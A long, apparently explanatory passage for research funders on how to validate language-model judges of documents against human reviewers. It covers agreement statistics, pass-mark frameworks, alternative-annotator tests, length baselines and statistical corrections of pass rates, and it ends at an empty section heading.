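Correlation is probably the most common statistic in research on model judges. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether correlation is sufficient. In the study, 54 models and three trained annotators compared 1,994 answers with reference answers and marked each one as wrong, partly right or right.

The researchers first measured Pearson correlation, which shows how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Thirty-six models had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average scores. The researchers then calculated each model's kappa with each annotator separately and compared it with the agreement between the annotators, which averaged 0.80. Only 27 of the 36 models also passed this second test.

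Han and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary model that scores everything 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1, which could have a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45. The real models that failed the second test did much better, with kappas between 0.71 and 0.75. This hypothetical case is therefore a stronger argument against relying on correlation than the results are. The human figure of 0.80 is also unusually high for document evaluation. These annotators had completed 350 practice tasks, had to reach 80% accuracy before they started and always had a reference answer, which grant reviewers never have.

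### Which people to compare with

An evaluator's agreement with people also depends on which people it is compared with. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used SummEval, a collection of 1,600 summaries of news articles that three experts and five online crowdworkers had rated separately. Both groups had the same summaries, criteria and instructions. The evaluator was Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model.

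| Criterion | Judge's correlation with experts | Judge's correlation with crowdworkers | Experts' correlation with crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Consistency with the article | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

This judge would have seemed reasonably good if compared only with the expert ratings, but useless if compared only with the crowd ratings.

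Each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so they were clearly not scoring at random. Their scores varied mainly with the article, while the experts' scores also varied with which system had written the summary. Between the smallest and largest versions of Qwen2.5 that Narayanan tested, the model's average correlation with experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but its correlation with crowdworkers stayed at or below about 0.05.

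The cause of the split is unknown. The experts and crowdworkers also followed different procedures. The experts scored everything twice and saw each other's first scores before the second round, and their alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71. The crowdworkers' alpha was 0.49, so the experts agreed less than the crowdworkers did until they saw each other's scores. High agreement within a panel can come from discussion, and it doesn't show that the panel is measuring the right thing.

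A funder should collect its reference reviews from the kind of people who would otherwise make the decision, working as they normally do. It should record their qualifications and whether they had seen each other's scores, because without these details the claim that an evaluator "agrees with humans" can mean almost anything. If two groups have a legitimate claim to judge the documents, such as scientists and patients for medical research, the funder should report agreement with each group separately, because a single average could hide a complete lack of agreement with one of them.

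An evaluator's measured performance also depends on whether its judgments are compared with people's preferences or with correct answers. In *Reliability without Validity*, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 models on MT-Bench, which records people's preferences, but 20th on JudgeBench, which has correct answers. A funder can't assume that an evaluator will detect an error in a research plan's budget just because it matches reviewers' opinions of the plan.

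### Consistent evaluators that disagree with people

Testing an evaluator's consistency requires no human reviewers, but repeated runs can fail to reveal position bias. *Reliability without Validity* gives two examples. Qwen 3 8B had the most repeatable verdicts of any model in the paper, with a reliability of 0.992 between runs. Yet when it was shown pairs of answers in both orders, it chose the answer in the same position about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a milder version of the same problem.

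Different models can also agree with each other without agreeing closely with human reviewers. Raina and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write legal assessments of human-rights cases about freedom of expression. Three senior law students and three other models rated, from 1 to 5, how thoroughly each assessment covered the steps in the Court's reasoning. The model judges agreed with each other much more than the students did (alpha of 0.41 versus 0.09), but their rank correlations with the students' average rating were only 0.16 to 0.33.

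Raina and colleagues conclude that the LLM judges shared a pattern that human judgment didn't follow. That may be right, but the human scores are a weak reference. The students' scores were within one point of each other on 87% of ratings. The students' alpha was low partly because nearly all their scores were 4 or 5, which left little variation. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) found the same effect in ratings of legal text, where kappa can even be negative when one score dominates.

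Noise in the students' scores also limits how well any judge can correlate with them. If we take the alpha of 0.09 as the reliability of one student's scores, the average of three students has a reliability of 3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09) = 0.23. Even a perfect judge would then have an expected correlation of only about √0.23 = 0.48 with that average. The best judge's correlation of 0.33 looks much better when compared with 0.48 than with 1.

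The students found the assessments weakest on whether a restriction was necessary in a democratic society, while with two of the three prompts the models gave their lowest scores to a different step. Noise is a less convincing explanation for this difference. However, students and models ranked the three prompts in the same order, so the models may have been good enough for choosing a prompt but not for scoring a particular case. The study had only 22 cases and three students, so we can't conclude much more from it.

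Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, avoids the problem of a noisy reference. Nine people scored 300 short answers from 0 to 100, and the average correlation between any two of them was 0.967, which is remarkably high. Two small models that can run on an ordinary computer then scored each answer three times:

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
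| Correlation with human average | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Mean signed error | +23.0 | +9.5 |
| Average size of error | 27.7 | 18.6 |

Disagreement among people can't explain correlations this low. The two models' scores also correlated more with each other (0.53) than either did with people's scores. Subtracting 23 points from Llama's scores would correct the average but leave the correlation at 0.275. On maths questions, Llama's correlation with people was 0.03, so its scores contained almost no information about which answers people thought were better.

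Both models are old and small. The answers came from GPT-2, an even older model whose writing has little in common with a grant application. Current models would surely do better. But an organisation choosing between the two on repeatability alone would have picked Llama, whose scores were further from the human scores.

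## Testing whether the evaluator can stand in for a human reviewer

If a funder's evaluator agrees with its reviewers at a QWK of 0.65, the funder still can't tell from that number alone whether the evaluator could replace a reviewer. Testing companies faced this problem long before chatbots, when they began using software to score student essays, and they set a fixed minimum level of agreement that the software had to reach. Newer methods instead compare the evaluator's performance with how well a human reviewer would have done on the same documents.

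### The 2012 pass marks

The best-known pass marks come from a framework that Williamson, Xi and Breyer published in 2012, drawing on practice at the American test maker ETS. Wood, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Establishing Standards of Best Practice in Automated Scoring*, list three of its conditions for using automated scores in a live exam:

- The QWK between automated and human scores is at least 0.70.
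- That QWK is no more than 0.10 below the QWK between two human raters.
- The average automated score is within 0.15 standard deviations of the average human score.

At the 0.70 threshold for correlation, the scoring model accounts for roughly half of the variation in scores (0.70² = 0.49), and the rest is error (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023, *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*). Requiring half is a convention, and a high-stakes exam might need more.

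The second condition rules out software that agrees acceptably with human raters but much less than they agree with each other. In the story-scoring study by Xiong and colleagues, the redesigned prompt reached a QWK of 0.814 in Grade 6, well above 0.70. But trained raters reached at least 0.94 with each other, a gap of at least 0.126, so the prompt would fail. In Grade 8 it reached 0.886 and would pass.

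An evaluator fails the third condition if it is too harsh or too generous. In the British grant study, Gemma's average score with the long instructions was 0.55 points above the reviewers' average. The reviewers' scores had a standard deviation of 0.81, so the difference was 0.68 standard deviations (0.55 / 0.81), more than four times the limit.

Williamson, Xi and Breyer also wanted evidence that these three numbers can't provide. They said an organisation should check the quality of the human scores, decide how large a disagreement needs another person to settle it, identify responses that software shouldn't score at all, and work out how automated scoring would change people's final results. Wood and colleagues add that the developer should describe which features of a response the software uses, so that others can judge whether it covers the quality the exam is supposed to measure. They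 also quote a 2002 warning that software which agrees completely with a human rater may have copied that rater's errors and biases.

### Why a rule of thumb isn't enough

The pass marks are still in use. In *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four language models on answers from Massachusetts state exams. They describe a QWK above 0.70 as generally acceptable and 0.80 as the target for live use.

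ETS's own researchers have criticised the standard measures. QWK compares the software with human scores that contain errors, so poor human scoring can drag it down. Casabianca and colleagues examine an alternative called the proportional reduction in mean-squared error (PRMSE), which compares the software with a "true score", the average that a response would get from all possible raters:

PRMSE = 1 − (average squared error in predicting the true score / variance of the true scores)

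A PRMSE of 1 means the software predicts true scores perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than giving everyone the average score. Nobody can observe true scores directly, but researchers can estimate the PRMSE if at least some responses have two human scores.

Casabianca and colleagues mention an exam item that easily met the usual standards, with a QWK of 0.86 and an average only 0.01 standard deviations from the human one, but had a PRMSE of just 0.25. (Figures calculated from exactly the same scores couldn't be that far apart, so these probably come from different samples or differently scaled scores.)

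Their experiment is better evidence. They took one item from an English test for schoolchildren, in which pupils described a picture for up to 2 points, distorted its automated scores in several ways, and recalculated the results of 11,532 pupils. Stretching the scores apart reduced the PRMSE to 0.678, and adding a constant to every score reduced it to 0.661. On a shortened version of the test, 98.7% of pupils kept their original performance level when the scores were stretched, but only 92.2% did when the constant was added, mainly because the extra points pushed a large group over the boundary between the two lowest levels. On the full test, where the item counted for less, more than 99% kept their level in both cases.

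The damage therefore varied widely at almost the same PRMSE, depending on the item's weight and the position of the boundaries. In the full test, 31 other items diluted the errors. A grant application may have only one overall score, so a funder should count how many past decisions the evaluator would have changed, whatever its QWK.

### The best score an evaluator could get

A fixed pass mark of 0.70 also doesn't account for how much the human scorers disagree. In *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, Uto (2026) calculates two more useful reference points for documents that two people have scored. The first is the QWK that a perfect scorer would reach against the average of the two human scores, which is below 1 because the human scores are noisy, as the law students' ratings were in the previous section. The second is the QWK that a scorer who makes as much error as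 a typical person would reach.

Uto treats each human score as the true score plus a random error. If the two raters make errors of the same size, and *r* is the correlation between their scores, the reliability of their average is:

reliability of the average = 2*r* / (1 + *r*)

The two ceilings are then:

perfect scorer = √(reliability of the average)

human-level scorer = √(*r* × reliability of the average)

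For one set of student essays, the correlation between two human raters (*r*) was about 0.721, so the reliability of their average score is 2*r* / (1 + *r*) = 1.442 / 1.721 = 0.838. A perfect scorer would therefore have a correlation of √0.838 = 0.915 with that average, and a human-level scorer would have a correlation of √(0.721 × 0.838) = 0.777.

The second figure is higher than 0.721 because of the averaging effect described in the previous section. A QWK of 0.75 against the average would be higher than the agreement between the two raters, but an evaluator with that score would still be slightly worse than a typical rater.

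The table shows the results of the same method for essays by English learners and for the British grant study, where the average rank correlation between individual reviewers was 0.24. The grant figures are rough because a rank correlation isn't quite what the formula requires.

| Documents | Agreement between two people | Human-level scorer | Perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays, one question | 0.721 | 0.777 | 0.915 |
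| English learners' essays, average of six traits | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.816 |
| British grant applications | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.62 |

If these grant figures are even roughly right, *no* evaluator could reach 0.70 against the average of two reviewers, even if it knew the true quality of every application. The pass mark would reject a perfect scorer. On the learners' essays, the best system that Uto lists had a QWK of 0.685, just below the pass mark but well above the human-level figure. (That system's developers divided the essays differently for training and testing, so the comparison isn't exact.)

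The calculation assumes that the raters' errors are independent. If both raters favour long essays, averaging their scores doesn't remove the bias. A scorer that judged only quality would then fall short of the calculated ceiling, while an evaluator that also favoured length could exceed the human-level figure. The ceilings are also estimates, and with only a few dozen documents they could be quite inaccurate.

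### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test with a yes-or-no result. It requires at least three people who have scored the same documents, and proceeds as follows:

1. Leave out one reviewer.
2. For each document, check whether the model or the left-out reviewer is closer to the remaining reviewers. A tie counts for both.
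3. Calculate the share of documents on which the model did at least as well as the reviewer, and the share on which the reviewer did at least as well as the model.
4. Subtract a margin from the reviewer's share, because the model is cheaper. The suggested margin is 0.2 if the reviewers are experts, 0.15 if they are trained but not expert, and 0.1 if they are crowdworkers.
5. Test whether the model's share is higher than this reduced share by more than chance would explain.
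6. Repeat the process for each reviewer, and apply a stricter standard to the results because several tests give several chances of a lucky win.
7. Pass the model if it wins against at least half the reviewers.

For example, suppose reviewers A, B and C give an application 4, 3 and 5, and the model gives it 4. When C is left out, the average of A and B is 3.5. The model's score is 0.5 away from that average and C's is 1.5 away, so the model wins. When A is left out, the average of B and C is 4, which equals both A's score and the model's, so they tie.

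Here are invented results for three expert reviewers and 50 documents:

| Left-out reviewer | Model closer | Tie | Reviewer closer | Model's share | Reviewer's share | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 14 | 16 | 68% | 60% | 0.012 |
| B | 15 | 16 | 19 | 62% | 70% | 0.16 |
| C | 22 | 14 | 14 | 72% | 56% | 0.002 |

Against reviewer A, the model's share is (20 + 14) / 50 = 68% and A's is (16 + 14) / 50 = 60%. The margin of 0.2 lowers the share the model has to beat to 40%. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the model if it didn't really beat the reduced share. Calderon and colleagues use the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction for multiple tests, which here compares the smallest p-value with 0.009, the next with 0.018 and the largest with 0.027. The model passes because it wins against two of the three reviewers, A and C, which is more than half.

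The result depends heavily on the margin. With a margin of 0.1, the same model would not win against any reviewer. Calderon and colleagues found the same sensitivity when they tested four models on ten real datasets. Nearly all passed when the margin was above 0.3, and nearly all failed when it was below 0.05. A funder should therefore fix the margin before it sees any results, and should be able to explain to applicants why it chose it. The suggested values also give the model the most leeway against experts, on the grounds that experts are the most expensive to replace, but a funder worried about bad decisions might reasonably want to allow less leeway.

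Each criterion needs its own test. On images of skin lesions, all the models Calderon and colleagues tried passed the test on features involving colour but did poorly on shape. Five criteria and three reviewers give 15 comparisons, and the correction for multiple comparisons should cover all of them.

If the funder has only one expert whose judgment it trusts, it can use a variant of the test that compares how close the model's scores and those of less expert reviewers come to the expert's. The model can look good on this variant if the other reviewers are poor.

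#### How a bad evaluator can pass

In SummEval, experts gave 89% of the news summaries a 5 for consistency with the article. A small Mistral model also gave mostly 5s, and it was the only model with such lopsided scores. It passed the test on that criterion, although its scores across all the criteria correlated with the human scores at only 0.12. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the rarer scores when the distribution is this uneven.

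Reviewers who barely agree with each other create a similar problem. Suppose three reviewers score grant applications, their scores follow a bell curve, and the correlation between any two reviewers is 0.24. By my calculation, an evaluator that gave every application the same average score, without reading any of them, would be closer to the other two reviewers than the left-out reviewer is on about 61% of applications, because each reviewer's score contains so much noise. With 50 applications and the expert margin, this evaluator would probably pass the test.

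Calderon and colleagues recommend always reporting how well the reviewers agree and using a margin below 0.1 when agreement is low. That helps, but in this example the constant score wins on most applications even with no margin. A funder should therefore also use a rank correlation to check that the evaluator's scores rise and fall with the reviewers' scores.

### AltRA-Test

The alternative annotator test needs the same people to score many of the same documents. A funder's archive rarely meets this requirement, because each application goes to reviewers who know its subject. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) presents a version of the test without it. Each document still needs at least three human scores, but they can come from different people each time, and the funder doesn't need to know who gave which score.

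The test compares two panels. One consists of three human scores for each document. The other is the same except that the model's score replaces one of the three, chosen at random. If the model is a good substitute, the mixed panel should agree with itself about as well as the human one does. Omar and colleagues measure this with Krippendorff's alpha, and allow the mixed panel a small loss:

allowed loss = 0.1 × (1 − alpha of the human panel)

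If the human panel has an alpha of 0.60, the allowed loss is 0.04, so the mixed panel needs an alpha above 0.56. An observed alpha of 0.59 could still be luck, so the software recalculates both alphas on a new sample drawn from the original documents, in which some appear more than once and others not at all. It does this several hundred times. The model passes if the mixed panel stays within the allowed loss in at least 95% of the samples.

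Alpha corrects for chance, so the test is harder to pass for an evaluator that gives every document the same score. In the grant example, such an evaluator would cut the panel's alpha from 0.24 to about 0.12. The allowed loss is 0.076, so this evaluator should fail.

Omar and colleagues first tried the test on simulated data, where they knew whether the model was more accurate than the people. With 200 documents, the test passed 98% of the better models and less than 5% of the worse ones. When it and the alternative annotator test wrongly passed worse models at the same rate, it passed more of the better ones.

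They then tested 18 models on 20 real datasets of text, images, audio and video. When the models reasoned before answering, they passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). The number rose to 95 (47%) if a model could pass with any of up to five prompting methods, although trying several methods also gives a model more chances to pass by luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one method. The task mattered more than the model. Every model passed at judging sentiment in restaurant reviews, and none passed on a dataset about persuasion.

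One of the image datasets had known correct answers, which allowed a direct check of the test. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompting method that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works when the people are mostly right. Their average accuracy here was 94%, but grant reviewers may not be mostly right.

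#### What a pass doesn't show

A pass is weak evidence when the human reviewers barely agree, because a model that scores at random can also pass. Suppose the human panel's alpha is 0.06 and the model's scores are random. Only one of the three pairs of scores in the mixed panel is between two people, so alpha drops by about two thirds, or 0.04. This is less than the allowed loss of 0.1 × 0.94 = 0.094, so the model passes. In the simulations, random scores never passed when human alpha was above 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2.

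Neither test detects errors that the model shares with the reviewers. If three reviewers overlook a fatal flaw in an application and the model does too, the mistake doesn't reduce agreement on the mixed panel. A model that spots the flaw and lowers its score does reduce agreement, which makes it more likely to fail the replacement test even though it judged the application better than the reviewers did.

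An evaluator can also pass the test while disagreeing with a minority of reviewers. In a dataset on the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when Omar and colleagues pooled all the human ratings. When the test was run separately for 13 demographic groups, only one model passed in every group, and the other three failed among Latinx raters. A funder whose reviewers belong to competing schools of thought could run the test separately for each school, if it has at least three reviews per application from each.

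Finally, AltRA-Test replaces only one of three human scores. A pass therefore supports using the evaluator alongside two human reviewers, but not replacing all three, because nobody would be left to disagree with its mistakes.

### How many documents the tests need

For the alternative annotator test, Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 documents, with each reviewer annotating at least 30. With a margin of 0.2, the best model on each dataset usually began to pass before 100 documents, and on half the datasets before 50. With a margin of 0.1, it typically needed 100 to 150 documents, and on three datasets it failed at every number tested.

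AltRA-Test needs about 100 documents. In the simulations, it passed 88% of the better models with 100 documents, 94% with 150 and 98% with 200. On the real datasets, models that passed with 300 documents needed a median of 111. The test needs more documents when judgments are yes-or-no or when each document has few human scores.

Reviewing 100 applications three times each would take 900 hours, at three hours per review. A funder whose past applications already have three independent scores each could run AltRA-Test without commissioning new reviews. Scores that reviewers changed after discussion would be unsuitable, because they would make the human panel look more consistent than it was.

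A good evaluator is likely to fail a test that has too few documents. Failing a small test therefore means only that the funder doesn't have enough evidence to replace any human reviewers, not that the evaluator is worse than they are.

### A test on German legal answers

*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) applied the alternative annotator test to long written answers, so it is more relevant to document evaluation than most studies. German law students learn to solve a case in fixed steps, from identifying the legal rule to applying it to the facts. The study used 45 answers to 15 exam-style cases. For each case, a person had written one answer alone and another with AI help, and a language model had written the third.

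Three reviewers from a pool of five graded each answer on a 100-point rubric, without knowing who or what had written it. The case's author also graded each answer, but not blind. GPT-5.4-mini then graded the answers using the same rubric and a model solution, which a grant reviewer would never have.

The judge's scores correlated at 0.76 with the average of the three blind reviewers' scores and differed from it by an average of 10.8 points in either direction. Cohen's kappa for whether an answer passed was 0.60. The judge was about as strict as the reviewers overall, with average scores 0.01 points apart.

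The highest and lowest of the three reviewers' blind scores for the same answer differed by 23.9 points on average. That gap isn't directly comparable with the judge's error of 10.8 points, which is a distance from the reviewers' average. But if the reviewers' scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 23.9 implies that a fourth reviewer would typically be about 13 points from the average of the other three, slightly further than the judge was.

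Uto's approach gives a similar answer. Nagl and colleagues report a reliability of 0.84 for the average of the reviewers, which implies about 0.64 for a single reviewer. A typical reviewer would then have a correlation of √(0.64 × 0.84) = 0.73 with the average, and a perfect one would have √0.84 = 0.92. The judge's correlation of 0.76 is therefore about what a typical human reviewer would achieve.

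The formal test gave less clear results. With a margin of 0.15, GPT-5.4-mini won against three of the five blind reviewers on human-written answers, which is enough to pass. Claude Opus 4.7 did the same, but four other models failed. With the case writer's grades as the expert reference and a margin of 0.2, GPT-5.4-mini again won against three of the five reviewers on human-written answers, but against none on model-written answers.

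The judge's pass is weak evidence because each reviewer had graded only 7 to 21 of the answers used in a test, far below the recommended 50 to 100. The 95% interval for the judge's share of wins ran from 0.15 to 0.95, so the true share could be low or very high. Nagl and colleagues call it a promising direction, not an established result.

The failure on model-written answers is just as uncertain. There were only 15, and each blind reviewer graded about nine on average, so even a good judge would struggle to pass a statistical test. But other results also suggest that the judge does worse on these answers. Its correlation with the blind reviewers was 0.64, against 0.76 on human-written answers, and its agreement on whether the legal result was correct was also lower. The study doesn't establish the cause, but a model can write fluent, well-organised answers that apply the wrong rule, and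 the judge may penalise those less than a student's clumsier mistakes.

Many grant applicants now write with AI help, so a funder can't rely on a test that used only older, human-written applications. The test should include recent ones, and the funder should report results for heavily AI-written applications separately if it can identify them.

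## Correcting scores for the evaluator's known errors

Once an organisation has compared its evaluator with people, it can use what it learned to correct the results. What it should correct depends on what it needs. A funder that compares each application with a cut-off needs individual scores on the same scale as the human ones. A regulator that wants to know what share of 10,000 company reports meet a disclosure rule only needs an accurate total. Both need a calibration set, meaning documents that people and the evaluator have both scored. (A better rubric can prevent some errors in the first place, so it should come first.)

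### Moving scores onto the human scale

The simplest correction rescales the evaluator's scores to have the same average and spread as the human scores. In the British grant study, a score of 5.11, one standard deviation above Gemma's average (4.82 + 0.29), would become 5.08, one standard deviation above the reviewers' average (4.27 + 0.81).

But Gemma's ranking agreed only weakly with the reviewers', and stretching its scores also enlarges its errors. Regression accounts for the weak agreement when it predicts the human score from the evaluator's. If the correlation is 0.19, the same application gets 4.27 + 0.19 × 0.81 = 4.42, so it fails a cut-off of 4.5 that it would pass if the spread were matched. Regression reduces the average error, but it pulls scores so close to the average that hardly any application would reach a high cut-off. Matching the spread passes about the right number of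 applications, but many of them are ones the reviewers would have failed.

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) combines the two methods. A regression turns the scores on separate criteria into a provisional score. If people gave 10% of the calibration documents a 6, the top 10% of provisional scores in that set become 6s. The same cutoff applies to new documents.

Rangel and Davalos tested calibration on their 1,000 American student essays. Before calibration, the best of their open-weight models had a QWK of 0.604, below the traditional pass mark of 0.70. The models bunched their scores in the middle and gave long essays much less credit than people did. The rank correlation between length and score was 0.73 for the human raters and 0.42 for the median model. The median model scored the shortest fifth of essays 0.52 points too high and the longest fifth 0.78 points too low.

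The researchers drew between 25 and 400 essays at random for calibration, tested the correction on the rest, and repeated this 40 times for each size. The correction gives every essay a continuous score and then divides the scores into six grades at five cut-points, chosen to agree as closely as possible with the human scores in the calibration set. One fit with 100 essays was:

continuous score = −6.91 + 0.57 × (average score from three models) + 1.39 × ln(number of words)

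The cut-points were 1.83, 2.52, 3.43, 4.08 and 5.03. Suppose all three models give a 3 to two essays, one of 610 words and one of 200. The longer essay's continuous score is about 3.7, which is above three cut-points, so it gets a 4. The shorter essay's continuous score is about 2.2, so it gets a 2.

These are the average QWKs on the essays left out of the calibration set:

| Scoring method | 25 calibration essays | 100 | 400 |
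|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, uncorrected | 0.540 | 0.575 | 0.590 |
| Best model with cut-points | 0.496 | 0.538 | 0.601 |
| Three best models with cut-points | 0.573 | 0.621 | 0.643 |
| Essay length alone | 0.648 | 0.688 | 0.706 |
| Three best models plus length | 0.716 | 0.758 | 0.771 |

(The first row is below 0.604 because a small calibration set doesn't always identify the best model.)

With 100 essays for calibration, word count alone matched human scores better than any open-weight model did. Combining three models with essay length gave an agreement of 0.758, about the same as the 0.745 between two human raters. The combination gave a 5 or 6 to 71% of the essays that people had scored that high, compared with 9% for the best uncorrected model. It also reduced the share of essays scored two or more points off from 6.6% to 3.2%. Adjusting only the cut-points made the best model worse,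 with 19.6% of essays scored two or more points off.

It is less clear that length beats the strongest proprietary models. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.748 with no correction, but Rangel and Davalos ran it on only 50 essays, so the plausible range runs from 0.59 to 0.85.

The correction mostly worked on new essay questions. When the researchers fitted it on six questions and tested it on the seventh, the average QWK was 0.74. But on a question about car-free cities, which had the longest essays, the correction lowered the QWK from 0.70 to 0.63. A funder that changes its page limit should therefore calibrate again.

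### The length baseline

A QWK of 0.604 is less convincing evidence that a model can judge essays when word count alone gets 0.688. Testing a baseline like this takes little work once the human scores exist. A funder could try word count, the number of references or the size of the applicant's last grant. If the evaluator doesn't agree with reviewers more closely than these baselines do, its agreement is weak evidence that it is judging the research.

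However, the models' scores captured more than length. After Rangel and Davalos controlled for length, the median model's correlation with human scores fell from 0.53 to 0.36, but every model's correlation stayed positive. This is why combining the models' scores with length worked better than using either alone.

A score based on length can agree with people's judgments because better answers are often longer. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), for each of six model judges, the median rank correlation between length and score within a question was between 0.60 and 0.74. But when one group of AI writers produced answers 2.3 times as long as another group's, the two groups' average scores were nearly equal, at 0.875 and 0.868. Longer answers to a question usually covered more of the rubric, but a wordier style did not raise the score.

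The link also stops holding once writers know that length counts. In the formula above, doubling the number of words adds 1.39 × ln(2) = 0.96 to the continuous score. If the models' scores stay the same, repeating the whole text would be enough to raise almost any essay by a grade. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) reports that duplicated text raised scores in older scoring software but generally lowered them in the language-model system it tested. Adding length to a model's score could let duplicated text raise scores again.

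The human raters may also have given too much credit for length. Kucia and colleagues, who used essays from the same collection, suggest that models rely less on length because they follow the rubric more strictly. Neither study establishes how much of the human preference for long essays was justified. Rangel and Davalos advise against using length for consequential decisions and recommend reporting it as a baseline instead.

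Other evaluators may reward length more than people do. To check, an organisation can subtract the human score from the evaluator's score for each document and see whether the difference grows with document length. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) demonstrates this on simulated scores with a built-in length bias. The paper's earlier checks of agreement and repeatability did not detect that bias.

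### Estimating how many documents truly pass

To correct a total, the organisation uses the calibration set to estimate the evaluator's sensitivity (the share of truly passing documents that it passes) and specificity (the share of truly failing documents that it fails). "Truly" here means according to the human reference, so the correction can't remove mistakes that people and the evaluator share.

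The evaluator's passes include truly passing documents that it got right and truly failing ones that it got wrong:

observed pass rate = true pass rate × sensitivity + (1 − true pass rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true pass rate gives:

true pass rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose an evaluator has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, and passes 60% of 1,000 applications. The corrected pass rate is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.60 = 50%. At that rate, 500 applications truly pass and 500 truly fail. The evaluator would pass 450 of the first group and 150 of the second, which gives the 600 passes observed.

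If specificity is really 0.60, the answer is 0.20 / 0.50 = 40%. A ten-point error in specificity, usually the less certain of the two rates, therefore moves the result by ten points.

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models and add a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in both rates. Its main part is this variance, where *p* is the observed pass rate, *t* the corrected one, *n* the number of documents the evaluator judged, and *m* the number of calibration documents of each kind:

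variance = [*p*(1 − *p*) / *n* + (1 − *t*)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / *m*(failing) + *t*² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / *m*(passing)] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

The first term is the uncertainty from judging a limited number of documents, and the other two come from the calibration set. With 1,000 applications and 100 calibration documents of each kind, the top line is 0.00024 + 0.000525 + 0.000225 = 0.00099. Dividing by 0.60² gives 0.00275. The square root is 0.052, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 10.3 points. (The full method also adjusts for small samples, which makes the interval about 39 to 60%.)

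The uncorrected rate would have a margin of only 3 points, but its interval, 57 to 63%, would miss the true rate. In simulations with these error rates and sample sizes, Lee and colleagues found that the corrected interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while the uncorrected one almost never did for most true pass rates. Running the evaluator on more documents hardly helps, because even with an unlimited number, uncertainty from the calibration set would leave a margin of 8.9 points.

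#### Dividing the calibration set

The organisation can narrow the interval by choosing how many passing and failing documents to include. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten of each to get rough error rates, then using this rule:

failing / passing = (1 / observed pass rate − 1) × √((1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity))

In the example, this ratio is 0.667 × √3 = 1.15, or about 107 failing and 93 passing documents out of 200. The rule is approximate and assumes that both error rates are small. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) derives a split without that assumption, giving 121 failing and 79 passing documents. The margin stays above 10 points with either split, so an equal split is fine here.

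The split between passing and failing documents matters more when most documents pass or most fail. If 90% of applications truly pass, Choi and colleagues' formula gives a split of about 171 passing and 29 failing documents, and the interval is about 15% narrower than with 100 of each. But this split is only good for estimating how many applications pass overall. A funder that also wants to know how many weak applications the evaluator passes still needs plenty of failing documents.

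If 15% of new applications fail, finding 100 failing ones would take about 670 reviews, so past rejections are a much cheaper source.

#### When a human sample works better

The funder could instead ignore the evaluator and have people review 200 applications chosen at random. If half pass, the margin of error is 6.9 points, compared with 10.3 when the 200 reviews are used for the correction. If half the documents pass and sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% for the correction to give a smaller margin than human reviews alone.

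Many evaluators don't reach that level. Choi and colleagues had eight models check each other's answers to multiple-choice questions. Even under ideal conditions, the correction needed fewer human labels than direct review in only 6 of 56 pairings, and in none of the 56 on questions with images. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but correcting its verdicts would have taken four times as many human labels as reviewing a random sample. Overall accuracy is misleading here too, because most of the answers were right.

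A better option is often to start with the human sample and use the evaluator to refine the estimate. Suppose people pass 51% of a random 200 applications, while the evaluator passes 62% of the same 200 and 60% of the rest. The evaluator's pass rate is 11 points too high in the sample, so subtracting 11 from 60 gives an estimate of 49%. This method is called prediction-powered inference. A version called PPI++ gives the evaluator's results less weight when they predict the human decisions poorly.

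At the earlier error rates, PPI++ has a margin of error of about 5.7 points with 200 randomly chosen reviews and another 1,000 applications that only the evaluator has judged. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on people's choices between chatbots, with human labels for 10% of the data. The sensitivity and specificity correction was almost useless with so few labels, because its 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, compared with 27 to 30 points for PPI++.

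However, PPI++ needs a random sample from the collection it is estimating. If the funder calibrates on last year's applications and this year's are much weaker, the PPI++ estimate will be biased. Lee and colleagues show that the older correction still works in that case, provided sensitivity and specificity haven't changed.

### When the correction fails

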